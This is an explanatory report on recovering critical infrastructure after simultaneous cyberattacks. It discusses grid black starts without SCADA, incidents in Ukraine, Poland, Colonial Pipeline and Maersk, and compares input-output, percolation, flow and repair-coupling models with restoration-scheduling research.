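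Operators can check readings against each other. The power entering one end of a line should match the power leaving the other, apart from small losses, and a crew can read a meter at the substation and phone in the result. These checks would probably expose a single altered device, but an intruder who controlled every device in an area might be able to make the false readings agree.

Suspicion of sabotage also makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Black starts failed in Spain, Portugal and South Australia without any attacker. After a cyberattack, operators would have to consider sabotage each time an island collapsed. They would lose hours searching for an intruder who wasn't there, but if they missed real sabotage, the next attempt might fail in the same way.

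### Power back in hours, remote control in months

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. According to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016), this was the first publicly documented power outage caused by a cyberattack, and it lasted up to six hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) gives a figure of three hours, but this refers to only one company's substations.

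Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They also disconnected the infected workstations and servers (Insurance Journal, 2016). The companies' IT systems took months to recover fully, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes.

Remote control was slow to return partly because the attackers had permanently disabled the controllers that connected substations to control rooms. In a second attack on Ukraine's grid, in 2016, they only switched such controllers off, which made restoration easier, according to investigators cited in C4ISRNET's *Hackers’ methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack*. The number of ruined field devices may therefore predict the length of a recovery better than the number of customers who lost power.

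Ukraine's quick restoration is only partly reassuring. The rest of the grid was still running, so crews could reconnect a district by closing a breaker. After a national blackout, the same crews would have had to use black-start units to power up separate sections of the grid, without being able to monitor the network from the control room.

### Restarting a grid without SCADA

American regulators examined that harder case, partly because of the attack in Ukraine. In 2017, FERC staff published a study, prepared with NERC, of how eight utilities and grid operators would restart a blacked-out grid without SCADA. All eight were anonymous volunteers. The reviewers had looked for competent organisations, including some that had been through blackouts or hurricanes.

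All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. Their black-start units and the next power stations in line could start without SCADA, and trained staff could join islands from the substations. Power station staff would control the frequency and report it to the control room by voice.

Most of the extra work would go into finding out what was happening. Crews would phone in readings from each important substation, and control room staff would mark up paper diagrams and track each island's generation and load in a spreadsheet. Connecting customers would be especially laborious because the control room, the power station and the field crew have to act together. If each block of customers took 20 minutes to connect instead of ten, an island with 20 blocks would take nearly seven hours instead of just over three.

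Delay is a problem for the substations too. Their backup batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight organisations said that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. Some had installed generators at every substation on their restoration paths. Elsewhere, crews would switch off whatever they could to make the battery last, and several organisations had portable generators to send.

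The crews would typically work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours if necessary, at sites that mostly lack food, water and toilets. Most participants expected traffic to delay the crews, and one had arranged helicopters. After practising a restart without SCADA, some also wanted security escorts for their field staff.

Restoration without SCADA depends heavily on voice communication. All the participants had satellite or other wireless backups, but those relying on satellite phones worried about limited capacity and delay on the line. All the participants worried that mobile networks would be overloaded. They preferred equipment they owned, which looks wise for a simultaneous attack, when public networks may be down just as calls surge.

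The study is encouraging, but it relies on the utilities' own accounts. The reviewers read plans, held discussions and visited the sites, but they did not test a restart without SCADA. Most participants had never practised such a restart. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has since run grid experiments under attack conditions.

The study also assumed that SCADA would be unavailable, which is easier to handle than a system that appears to work but shows false readings. Some fallback methods also rely on computers, such as digital relays that technicians read at the substation. An intruder could have altered those too.

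### Why operators might keep islands apart

Operators normally join islands as soon as they can, but participants in the study said they might wait if SCADA was still unavailable, or if nobody knew whether the cause of a cyberattack had been removed. While the islands were separate, a second failure would black out one of them instead of the whole restored area.

Suppose operators have built four islands with 1,000 MW of generation each, serving equal numbers of customers. If one collapses, three quarters of the restored customers keep their power, whereas everyone might have lost it if the four had been joined. But losing a 200 MW generator removes 20 percent of a small island's capacity, compared with 5 percent if the four were joined. The separate islands also cannot share reserves, and each needs its own team to balance its supply and demand.

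Keeping islands apart electrically works best if operators also separate the control networks or run the islands by hand. Otherwise, an intruder on a shared network could still reach all the islands' control systems. If customers are waiting for power that a neighbouring island could supply, pressure to reconnect will grow, perhaps before investigators have an answer.

### Restoring service with the attacker still inside

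On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, found that the farms kept generating but grid operators could no longer control them remotely. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The same loss of control would matter more during a black start, as it did in Spain, where operators could not control small solar installations.

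A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and part of its water treatment at around 7:00. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the staff started restoring the equipment at about 7:30, but the attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10. Until then, the attacker might have been able to undo their work.

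The attacker had also changed passwords and network settings to slow the recovery, but staff restored the affected controllers by resetting them to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

However, resetting the controllers erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had kept its records through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Restoring the heat first was probably right in winter. But where copying the logs takes only a few minutes, it may be worth the delay, especially after a simultaneous attack, when other operators could use the evidence to look for the same intruder.

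The plant had reported the event only for information, but CERT Polska knew of similar events and investigated it as a possible attack. Polish officials had announced in January that there was no blackout "or other negative consequences", according to gov.pl's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026). That was true for customers, but the announcement would not have alerted another plant with an unexplained shutdown.

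### Stopping as a precaution

Colonial Pipeline, by contrast, knew in May 2021 that it was under attack and stopped its pipeline, although the pipe and pumps were intact. It began restarting after five days, a delay that came largely from uncertainty about its computers. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that he had approved a ransom of $4.4 million because managers did not know how far the intruders had got or how long it would take to bring the pipeline back.

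A precautionary shutdown can still be the better choice. Suppose that shutting down interrupts service for five days, and that continuing to operate risks damage that would take 60 days to repair. Counting only days of lost service, shutting down is better if the chance of such damage is above one in twelve. In the first hours, nobody can estimate that chance well.

### The order of a rebuild

Manual operation gives a utility time to rebuild, but it occupies the staff who would do the rebuilding. Suppose a utility has 150 qualified field staff and needs one person at each of 60 substations around the clock. With 12-hour shifts, that takes 120 people a day and leaves 30 for the rebuild. If those 30 work in pairs and each pair checks two sites a day, they need about a week to get through 200 sites, while all 150 could do it in less than two days.

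The most detailed recent study of the rebuild itself, *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026), reviews research, official guidance and incident reports on ransomware in manufacturing. It identifies nine ways recovery goes wrong, such as trusting a contaminated backup or reconnecting equipment before anybody has checked it. The study and the Australian guidance on recovery together suggest rebuilding in roughly the following order.

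| Stage | What staff restore | What they check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and identity | Clean computers for administrators, new passwords, and the service that controls who may log in | No unknown accounts or leftover access for outsiders |
| Control software | Servers, engineers' workstations, and the programs and settings of controllers | The copies date from before the intrusion and work together |
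| Isolated test | The control system, cut off from live equipment | Displays, alarms and commands behave as they should |
| Field reconnection | A few sites at a time | Readings match instruments on site, and crews can return to manual operation |
| Outside connections | Office systems, suppliers and other utilities | Each connection is necessary, and staff are monitoring it |

Identity systems come first in recovery because an intruder who still has a working administrator account can take over each system as soon as staff rebuild it. In June 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that Maersk had backups of almost all its servers but could find no backup of its domain controllers, the machines that held its user accounts and decided who could log in. The controllers had been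 copying their data to one another, but the attack wiped them at the same time.

One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. The local internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees flew it to Britain. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and had handled most of its usual volume by hand in the meantime. An electricity or water company might also keep serving customers manually during a rebuild, but Maersk could fly people and data around the world because the airlines were still working.

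The Ghanaian copy was useful because NotPetya spread quickly, so data from shortly before the attack was clean. Backups are harder to trust after a long intrusion. At the smaller Polish plant, the attacker had been in the network for 11 days. At a larger one, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from as early as March 2025, nine months before the attack, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. If that plant had kept only 90 days of backups, every copy would have dated from after the first signs of intrusion.

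Chiu therefore recommends choosing a backup based on evidence that it is clean, even if a newer one exists. An older copy may lack recent changes, such as the settings for a new pump. This is probably less of a problem for controllers than for billing records, because controller programs change less often. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping tested offline copies of controllers' built-in software and settings, and storing spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly.

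The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise A System Recovery Plan* warns that recovery from ransomware often means wiping a system and starting over. Even a clean copy of the software may not run until it contacts a licence server. CISA advises operators to look for such dependencies in advance and to practise replacing compromised systems, according to *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

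Reconnecting systems that have been isolated for weeks carries its own risks, because they may have missed security updates. Staff will have moved files to them on portable drives, which can carry malicious software, and the computers that scan those drives may also be out of date, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. Reconnecting a few sites at a time limits the damage if a check has missed something.

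### How far the evidence from factories carries over

Chiu defines a minimum recovery as the smallest set of systems, people and suppliers that can safely do one limited job. Everything the job depends on must be available, staff must trust it, evidence must support that trust, and the plant must have approved its use as safe. In one example, a factory makes a single group of products for 48 hours, using reset passwords and a verified older backup, while the rest of the factory stays shut. A water utility could similarly supply one district by controlling pumps locally and doing laboratory tests by hand.

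The advice on identity, backups and staged reconnection should also suit utilities, because they use many of the same kinds of computers and controllers. The timing is harder to apply, because a factory can usually stay closed until its checks are finished, even though this hurts its owner and customers. A grid operator in a blackout has to weigh each hour of checking against the risk that batteries in substations and telephone exchanges will run out, and may have to restore power by hand before the rebuild has properly begun. Utilities also have equipment at hundreds of unstaffed sites, whereas a factory's is mostly in one place.

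Chiu, the only author, does not estimate how often each kind of failure occurs and did not read all of the core studies in full. Many of the 797 sources in the final set serve only as background. Chiu left reinfection during recovery out of the nine failures because there was too little public evidence of it. Reinfection may be uncommon, or companies may rarely report it, so there is little basis for judging how many hours of delay the extra checking is worth.

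## What do models of interdependent infrastructure predict, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers have built many models of how damage to one service affects others. An important difference between them, for simultaneous attacks, is whether damaging two services at once can do more harm than the total from damaging each alone. In some models it never does, while in others two losses that would each be survivable can together bring down everything. The results differ mostly because the models represent dependence in different ways, and researchers have checked few of the models against real outages. The prediction with the most direct evidence is that damage to one service slows the repair of another.

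### Input-output models

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for a model of how industries buy from one another. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, turned it into a model of failure. Its main quantity is inoperability, the share of a sector's normal function that is lost, and its equation is

q = Aq + c

Here c is the direct damage to each sector, A is a table of how strongly each sector depends on each of the others, and q is the total loss in each sector. Suppose there are only two sectors, and that power depends on telecoms by 0.2 and telecoms on power by 0.6. These numbers are invented. The equation then becomes

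power loss = 0.2 × telecoms loss + direct damage to power

telecoms loss = 0.6 × power loss + direct damage to telecoms

If an attack directly removes 0.3 of the power sector's function, telecoms lose 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The power sector then loses another 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, telecoms lose a little more as a result, and so on. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) presents the model as a repeated calculation of this kind. The calculation converges if the dependence is not too strong, which for two sectors means that the product of the two coefficients must be less than one. Here it is 0.12. The formula q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, gives the end point directly.

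| Direct damage | Power lost | Telecoms lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to power | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 to telecoms | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 to both | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Apart from rounding, the last row is the sum of the other two. This would be true for any coefficients, because the equation is linear. An input-output model therefore cannot show that simultaneous damage is worse than the sum of its parts, and a planner who uses one to study a simultaneous attack has assumed that it is not.

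The model also gives impossible results when the damage is large. Direct damage of 0.8 to each sector produces losses of 1.09 and 1.45, where 1 is a total loss. Capping losses at 1 fixes this, but then a simultaneous attack looks milder than two separate ones.

Haimes and Jiang presented the linear equation as a first approximation to a more general model. In a later set of slides, *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, Haimes (2006) advised using the equation for changes that are small compared with the whole economy. He also noted that the basic model leaves out time and substitution, such as a factory switching to another fuel. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) adds that the model ignores redundancy, so it treats a telephone exchange with a generator the same as one without.

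A dynamic version of the model adds recovery times. In one of Haimes's case studies, an electromagnetic pulse disables all electric power in a region of the northeastern United States, along with much of its electronic equipment. Restoring power in 30 days instead of 60 saves about $12 billion. A complete loss of power is not a small change, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Adding recovery times also does not fix the problem with simultaneous damage. If each sector recovers at a fixed rate, the predicted loss on each day is still the sum of the losses that the attacks would cause separately.

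The great advantage of these models is that they use existing data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables of what industries buy from one another, and Haimes's team used them to cover nearly 500 sectors. But spending is a poor measure of need, because a phone company may spend a small part of its budget on electricity and still be unable to operate without it. The inoperability model is also simpler than its vocabulary suggests. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reports a criticism by the economists Dietzenbacher and Miller that inoperability is just the loss in Leontief's original model divided by normal output.

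*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) shows how much a model's results depend on its treatment of electricity. It applies several input-output models to three American outages, including the Texas outages of February 2021. In the inoperability model, other industries lose output according to what they normally trade with the electricity sector. In the paper's critical-input model, losing a given percentage of electricity stops the same percentage of all production. The paper also measures the size of the outage in three ways. The table gives the estimated indirect losses within the United States from the Texas outages.

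| How they measured the outage | Inoperability model | Critical-input model |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that customers went without power | $45 million | $5.8 billion |
| Electricity not delivered | $130 million | $16.8 billion |
| Drop in night-time light seen by satellite | $100 million | $13.0 billion |

The estimate depends much more on the choice of model, which changes it by a factor of about 130, than on the measure of the outage, which changes it by a factor of up to three. The true figure probably lies between the two columns, since most businesses need electricity but some have generators or can catch up later.

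Sprintson and Oughton could not settle the matter by comparing their estimates with observed losses. For Texas, one of their benchmarks was an earlier estimate of $664 million, which also came from an inoperability model. Another was an official figure of up to $27.2 billion, but they caution that total storm costs include property damage. They also cite a study of the 2003 North American blackout, which estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion over three days, including $2.12 billion directly from the loss of power. Even if such dollar estimates were accurate, an operator could not use them to determine whether a pumping station can restart, though they could help a government decide how much to spend on resilience.

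### Percolation models

Percolation theory describes mathematically how a network breaks apart as it loses nodes or links. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) applies it to two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a network of power stations that supply electricity to a network of computers, which control the stations. In the model, the nodes in each network are linked at random, and each node has exactly one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

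The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail at random, which makes their partners in the second network fail. The initial failures also cut other nodes in the first network off from its largest cluster, so those nodes and their partners fail too. The losses in the second network then cut off more nodes there, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes are cut off.

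Let k be the average number of links per node in each network, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share still working at the end. In very large networks, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to a short form:

one network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It is squared in the second equation because a node and its partner each need such a link.

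A single network with k links per node keeps a working cluster as long as p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, is above 1/k. Two interdependent networks need p to be above 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75 percent of its nodes, but an interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 percent. The working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as nodes are lost, while the pair still has a cluster of 1.2564/k, or 31 percent of its nodes in this example, just before it collapses completely.

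Solving the equations for four links per node gives the following results.

| Random damage | Still working in a damaged network, if the networks are separate | Still working in both, if they depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 25% of one network | 71% | 64% |
| 38% of one network | 55% | 37% |
| 39% of one network | 54% | 0% |
| 25% of each network | 71% | 0% |

The last row bears on simultaneous attacks. Losing a quarter of either network alone leaves almost two thirds of the pair working. Losing a quarter of each, independently, leaves only 56 percent of the partnerships intact (0.75 × 0.75), which is below the threshold, so everything stops. The combined damage is much worse than the sum of the separate losses, the opposite of the input-output result.

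Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, no longer protect networks that depend on each other. Hubs hold a single network together after random failures, but in an interdependent pair a hub can fail because its partner in the other network, which may have few links, has failed. For the same average number of links, networks with a few large hubs are therefore more fragile in pairs than networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links.

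Computer simulations matched these equations very closely, but the simulated networks followed the same rules as the equations, so the match is no evidence about real infrastructure. Several of the rules are clearly wrong for power and communications. A telephone exchange with batteries does not stop when its substation does, and a substation that loses contact with the control room usually keeps carrying current. Another problem for studying recovery is that the model counts any part that separates from the largest cluster as failed, whereas operators build such islands on purpose in a black start.

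The model may underestimate the damage because it leaves out overloads. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, notes that overloads within each network, combined with failures passing between networks, can cause more damage than the dependence alone. The model's exact threshold is therefore of little use to a planner, but the possibility of a threshold is still worth taking seriously, since a country could come through several moderate incidents without learning how close it was to one.

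### Flow models

When a power line fails, its current redistributes over all the remaining paths at once, according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, so the next line to overload may be far away. During a 1996 blackout in the western United States, many successive failures were hundreds of miles apart.

Flow models represent this physics. In the simplest version, the power on a line equals the difference in phase angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance. The phase angle difference is how far one end's voltage wave runs ahead of the other's, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. The computer calculates every flow, removes an overloaded line, rebalances supply and demand in any part that has broken away, and repeats these steps until no line is overloaded.

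Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a flow model with topological measures, which use only the pattern of connections. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, with more than 29,000 nodes in all. For each failure, they calculated a topological measure, how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach, and the size of the blackout in the flow model.

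Across all the simulations, the correlation between the topological measure and blackout size was 0.477, so the measure accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10 percent of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. The two measures agreed better when averaged over many simulations, so topology may be good enough for comparing kinds of network, but it predicts the effect of a particular failure poorly. Hines and colleagues also point out that two earlier topological studies, using similar data, reached opposite conclusions about which failures do the most harm.

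How a model represents the physics can also change whether interdependence appears harmful or helpful. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) joined a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communications network. Where a connection to the control centre survived, operators in the model could see an overload and reduce generation or demand before it spread. The researchers then tried three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks.

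| Assumption | Effect of connecting more of the grid to communications |
|---|---|
| Communications keep working whatever happens to the grid | Lower risk of a large blackout |
| A communications node becomes more likely to fail as its area loses more power | Lower risk, though the benefit is smaller |
| The power equipment at a node also trips as soon as its communications fail | Higher risk |

For comparison, Korkali and colleagues ran a percolation model similar to that of Buldyrev and colleagues, in which the safest arrangement was no connection. The percolation model includes the harm that communications can do but not the benefits. Korkali and colleagues regard their third assumption as the most pessimistic, because utilities design their systems to avoid it.

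Their result is reassuring about storms and random faults, but less so about an attack that disables communications first. Under the first two assumptions, the grid would then behave as if the connection had never been built. The outcome would be worse if the utility had come to rely on remote control and had reduced its field staff. The simulations also cover at most 30 minutes of a cascade. They model how far a blackout spreads, but most recovery problems begin later, when batteries run down.

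A moderate number of connections between networks may be best in some systems. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models networks in which overloads can spill from one into another. Some interconnection reduces the largest cascades because each network can absorb part of the other's excess load, but it makes small cascades more common. Isolation has the reverse effect, which the paper compares to putting out every small forest fire, a practice that can lead to larger fires later. Grid operators face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to join islands during a restoration.

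Flow models have their own gaps. Engineers have good methods for calculating the effects of losing a single line or generator, since grids are designed to survive that. But according to Korkali and colleagues, the technology for modelling long chains of failures "is not mature", and no single model includes everything that can happen. Simplified flow equations usually assume normal voltage everywhere. A model built on that assumption could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout of April 2025, in which excessive voltage was the main mechanism. It would also miss the voltage surges that can stop a black start.

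Detailed models also need detailed data, which Nazari and colleagues describe as often hard to get. Hines and colleagues obtained theirs through a federal procedure for sensitive energy information and removed the actual locations. These restrictions have good security reasons, but they make independent checking difficult. The problem is presumably worse for a model covering power, gas and telecommunications, because the owners of all three would have to share data.

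### Two models from 2026

A recent estimate seems to support the idea that simultaneous failures are disproportionately bad. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026), in *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems*, report that damage to a grid is nearly eight times greater under cascading and simultaneous failures than under isolated stress. They built an index from three scores between 0 and 1, for physical, operational and digital damage:

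index = average of the three scores + γ × (the three scores multiplied together)

The researchers set γ to 0 for an isolated failure and to 1 when all three kinds of damage occur together, so the extra harm from simultaneity is partly an assumption. The isolated case, in which one solar plant fails, has an average score of 0.13. The joint case, in which six plants fail, has an average score of 0.71 plus an extra term of 0.35, which makes it about eight times as bad. Without the extra term, it would be about 5.3 times as bad. The joint case also removes 5.9 times as much generating capacity, so most of the eightfold difference comes from comparing a small failure with a large one.

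The simulation behind the index is more informative than the index itself. On a standard test grid with 39 nodes, the grid recovered within seconds after losing one plant, but when it lost six, its generators fell out of step and it collapsed. This threshold comes from the physics rather than from γ. But the six-plant case also had 25 percent higher demand, so the number of failed plants was not the only difference. A headline figure of 46 times in the same paper also includes severe weather and economic and regulatory weaknesses, which multiply the index by definition.

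In *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) used almost 1.4 million county-level records of American power outages from 2015 to 2023. They grouped the counties that were repeatedly among the worst affected into 21 regions and used each region's record to decide how many nodes should fail at the start of a simulation, and how badly. In the most damaging scenarios, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power nodes.

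This finding fits several past blackouts, in which mobile networks gradually failed as their batteries ran down. But the model used real data only for its starting conditions. It simulated the cascades on a 118-node test grid that does not correspond to any region, and Ganbold and colleagues say the results are not predictions for a specific utility. Nobody has tested the 2.5 figure against the number of phone masts that failed in recorded outages.

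### Evidence from real outages

Models of the power grid alone have the best record. Korkali and colleagues write that physics-based models support conclusions about blackout risk that agree well with historical data. The agreement is more about how often blackouts of different sizes occur than about how any particular blackout unfolds, and it does not extend to failures that spread between sectors.

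There is less evidence of failures cascading between networks than the large literature on the subject suggests. Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, found no convincing evidence from real systems of failures spreading through one network after another. Phone networks and some railways do stop without electricity, but their failure rarely causes further failures in the grid. In Italy's 2003 blackout, the usual example of a cascade between power and communications, communications failures hampered the operators and prolonged the outage but did not spread it.

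The Texas crisis came a few months after their paper and involved a feedback loop between gas and electricity of the kind percolation models describe. But cold weather directly caused most of the damage to both industries, so the crisis only partly supports the theory that failures cascade from one system to another.

Danziger and Barabási argue that services affect one another mainly through repair. A flooded road, for example, can keep a crew from reaching a power cut. They collected records of more than 5 million American power outages in 2019 from utilities' online maps. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages about 95 percent of the time. In large disasters, crews completed far fewer repairs than this pattern would predict.

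A shortage of crews could explain that, so the researchers looked for a case that would separate the two explanations. In September 2019, a tropical storm flooded parts of the Houston area. More than 30 kilometres from the flooded roads, crews repaired over 95 percent of outages within ten hours, about as fast as without a storm. Within 5 kilometres, 40 percent of outages were unrepaired after ten hours. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs across the whole area.

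This is the most direct evidence for any of these models, but it probably overstates the effect of the flooded roads. Flood water also damages electrical equipment and makes it dangerous to work on, so some repairs near those roads would have been slow even if the roads had been open.

In their model, the speed of repair depends on the state of the supporting network nearby:

repair speed = normal speed × (1 − α × damaged share of the supporting network)

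The number α runs from 0, where the other network makes no difference to repairs, to 1, where repairs stop if the other network is completely down. As a simplified example, suppose that two networks support each other and start with the same damage, and that crews in each can restore 5 percent of their network per hour when the other is working.

| Share of each network down at the start | Only one network damaged | Both damaged, α = 0.8 | Both damaged, α = 1 |
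|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| 90% | 18 hours | 32 hours | 46 hours |
| 100% | 20 hours | 40 hours | Never |

Each network has its own crews in this example, so without dependence both would be repaired in the time given in the second column. At moderate damage, the dependence adds a few hours, and it hardly matters whether α is 0.8 or 1. After a total loss, that difference determines whether the country recovers at all. The bottom right cell shows the bootstrap dependency again. The full model of Danziger and Barabási has a similar trap, which they call a "catch 22", in which neither network can repair itself without the other once damage passes a certain level. They also conclude that restarting a broken system is harder than keeping a damaged one going.

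Nobody seems to know α for the services that a cyberattack would be most likely to disable. The Houston evidence is about roads, which a cyberattack would probably leave open. For remote control of the grid, α is apparently below 1, since the American utilities that regulators questioned in 2017 all said they could restart without SCADA, but more slowly. If voice communications failed as well, α could be close to 1. Models used to choose a repair order also need α, because repair times are among their inputs. A utility could estimate it roughly by timing the same restoration drill twice, once with its usual communications and once with only its emergency radios.

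## In what order should services be restored?

Recovery teams should usually start with the systems that others need in order to restart, even if those systems serve few customers directly. But some sites will run out of battery or fuel before their turn comes, and several operators may need the same specialists at once.

### A restart with five jobs

Suppose an attack has disabled the control systems for power, telecoms and gas in one region. The hours below are invented.

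| Job | Hours | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild power control | 12 | Nothing |
| Rebuild telecoms | 8 | Nothing |
| Rebuild gas control | 10 | Nothing |
| Energise a cranking path | 6 | Power control and telecoms |
| Start wider generation | 8 | Gas control and the cranking path |

If each rebuild has its own specialist team, grid staff can begin the cranking path at hour 12 and wider generation at hour 18, and finish at hour 26. The longest chain of jobs (12 + 6 + 8 hours), which schedulers call the critical path, determines that finish time. Telecoms could be four hours late, or gas control eight hours late, without delaying the finish.

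Suppose one team has to do all three rebuilds. If it rebuilds gas control last, power control and telecoms are ready at hour 20. Grid staff then energise the cranking path while the team rebuilds gas control. Gas control is ready at hour 30, and the restart takes 38 hours. If the team rebuilds gas control first or second, grid staff can't start energising the cranking path until hour 30, and the restart takes 44 hours.

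| Specialist teams | Gas last | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 38 hours | 44 hours |
| Two | 26 hours | 34 hours |
| Three | 26 hours | 26 hours |

Adding a second team shortens the recovery by 12 hours if the teams work in the right order, but adding a third doesn't shorten it further. The benefit of faster methods also depends on the number of teams. Cutting the telecoms rebuild from eight hours to four would end the recovery four hours sooner with one team, but no sooner with three.

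If a single team does the work and restores gas last, the restart takes 38 hours whether telecoms or power control goes first. But starting with telecoms would bring back phone service, including emergency calls, at hour 8 instead of hour 20, which is a good reason to do that first.

Real jobs are often linked more loosely than these. *Interdependent Network Restoration* (Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, 2014) describes several kinds of link that appeared after Hurricane Sandy hit the US East Coast in 2012. Some were strict. For example, crews could not clear a road until someone had inspected the fallen power lines on it. In other cases, one repair only sped up another, such as restoring power to the pumps in a flooded tunnel so that it drained faster. A petrol station could reopen with either grid power or a generator. A phone company had to refuel the generator at a mast unless grid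 power returned in time. If a generator can run a site, planners can put off reconnecting it to the grid for a while.

### Sound plans that fail together

In the example, the power, telecoms and gas companies might each have a sound, tested plan to rebuild their systems, in 12, 8 and 10 hours respectively, with help from the same contractor. If the contractor has only one team, it has to do the three jobs one after another, and the last company waits 30 hours to have its systems back. None of the companies could have discovered this by testing only its own plan.

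Plans can also clash when every company has its own crews. *Interdependent Scheduling Games* (Abeliuk, Gaspers and colleagues, 2016) models companies that each restore one service per step and earn points for every step a service is running. The points could stand for customers served. In a small example, one company's services are worth 10, 1 and 1 points per step, and another's are worth 100, 100 and 1. The two 100-point services depend on low-value work by the first company.

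| What the first company does | Its points | The other company's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores its most valuable service first | 33 | 303 | 336 |
| Restores its most valuable service last | 15 | 501 | 516 |

The first company would have to give up 18 points for the other company to gain 198. A manager who answers only to the first company's customers has little reason to make that trade unless somebody asks, pays or orders the company to.

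Sometimes a company can help the others without losing anything. In another example, all services are equally valuable and the other companies' services all depend on one service, whose owner earns the same whether it restores that service first or last. With four companies and ten services each, the total value across all four companies is about 2.6 times higher if the owner restores it first. Asking the owner to do so might be enough, if the companies can still reach each other.

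The model excludes circular dependencies, so it cannot represent a bootstrap dependency. It is also hard to solve in the worst case, although Abeliuk and colleagues found the best joint schedule in about ten minutes or less for random cases with ten companies, each with 70 services.

### How restoration optimisation works

Researchers use optimisation software to search for the best order of repairs across several networks. They commonly formulate this task as the interdependent network design problem. Its solution is the cheapest restoration plan that stays within limits on budget, resources and operations, according to *Deep Learning-based Resource Allocation for Infrastructure Resilience* (2020).

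Smith, González and colleagues (2017), in *Interdependent Network Recovery Games*, set out the model in full. For every period, the software chooses which components to repair, such as substations or pumping stations, and calculates how much power and water reach users. It looks for the plan that minimises this sum over all periods:

total cost = repairs + site preparation + penalties for unmet or surplus supply + cost of moving power and water

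A damaged component can work only when crews have repaired it and whatever it depends on in the other network is working. Crews can make only a limited number of repairs in each period. If they repair two components in the same place together, they need to prepare the site only once.

The penalties for unmet demand push the software to restore service early, and they also set its priorities. If planners penalise a missing litre of water ten times as heavily at a hospital as at a house, they have made a political decision, although it may look like a technical setting.

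### What joint planning is worth

Sharkey and colleagues tested a similar model on power, telecoms, water and wastewater networks in New Hanover County, North Carolina. They simulated damage from a strong hurricane and gave each network two repair crews for about a week. They scored each network by the share of its lost service that its crews restored over that time. The table compares the combined score with that of a single central planner.

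| How the companies plan | Loss compared with central planning |
|---|---|
| Each assumes that services it has lost from others will stay down, until it learns of completed repairs | 19.72% |
| The same, but companies announce repairs when they start them | 16.61% |
| Each assumes that the others' services will return immediately | 15.24% |
| The power company shares its plan and the others adapt | 9.47% |

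Sharing the power company's plan cut the loss under the best uncoordinated method by more than a third, and nobody had to give up control of their crews. The other three networks in this case depended on power but not on each other, so once they knew the power company's plan, planning jointly could not improve their results. The remaining 9.47 percent loss must therefore come from the order in which the power company repaired its own network.

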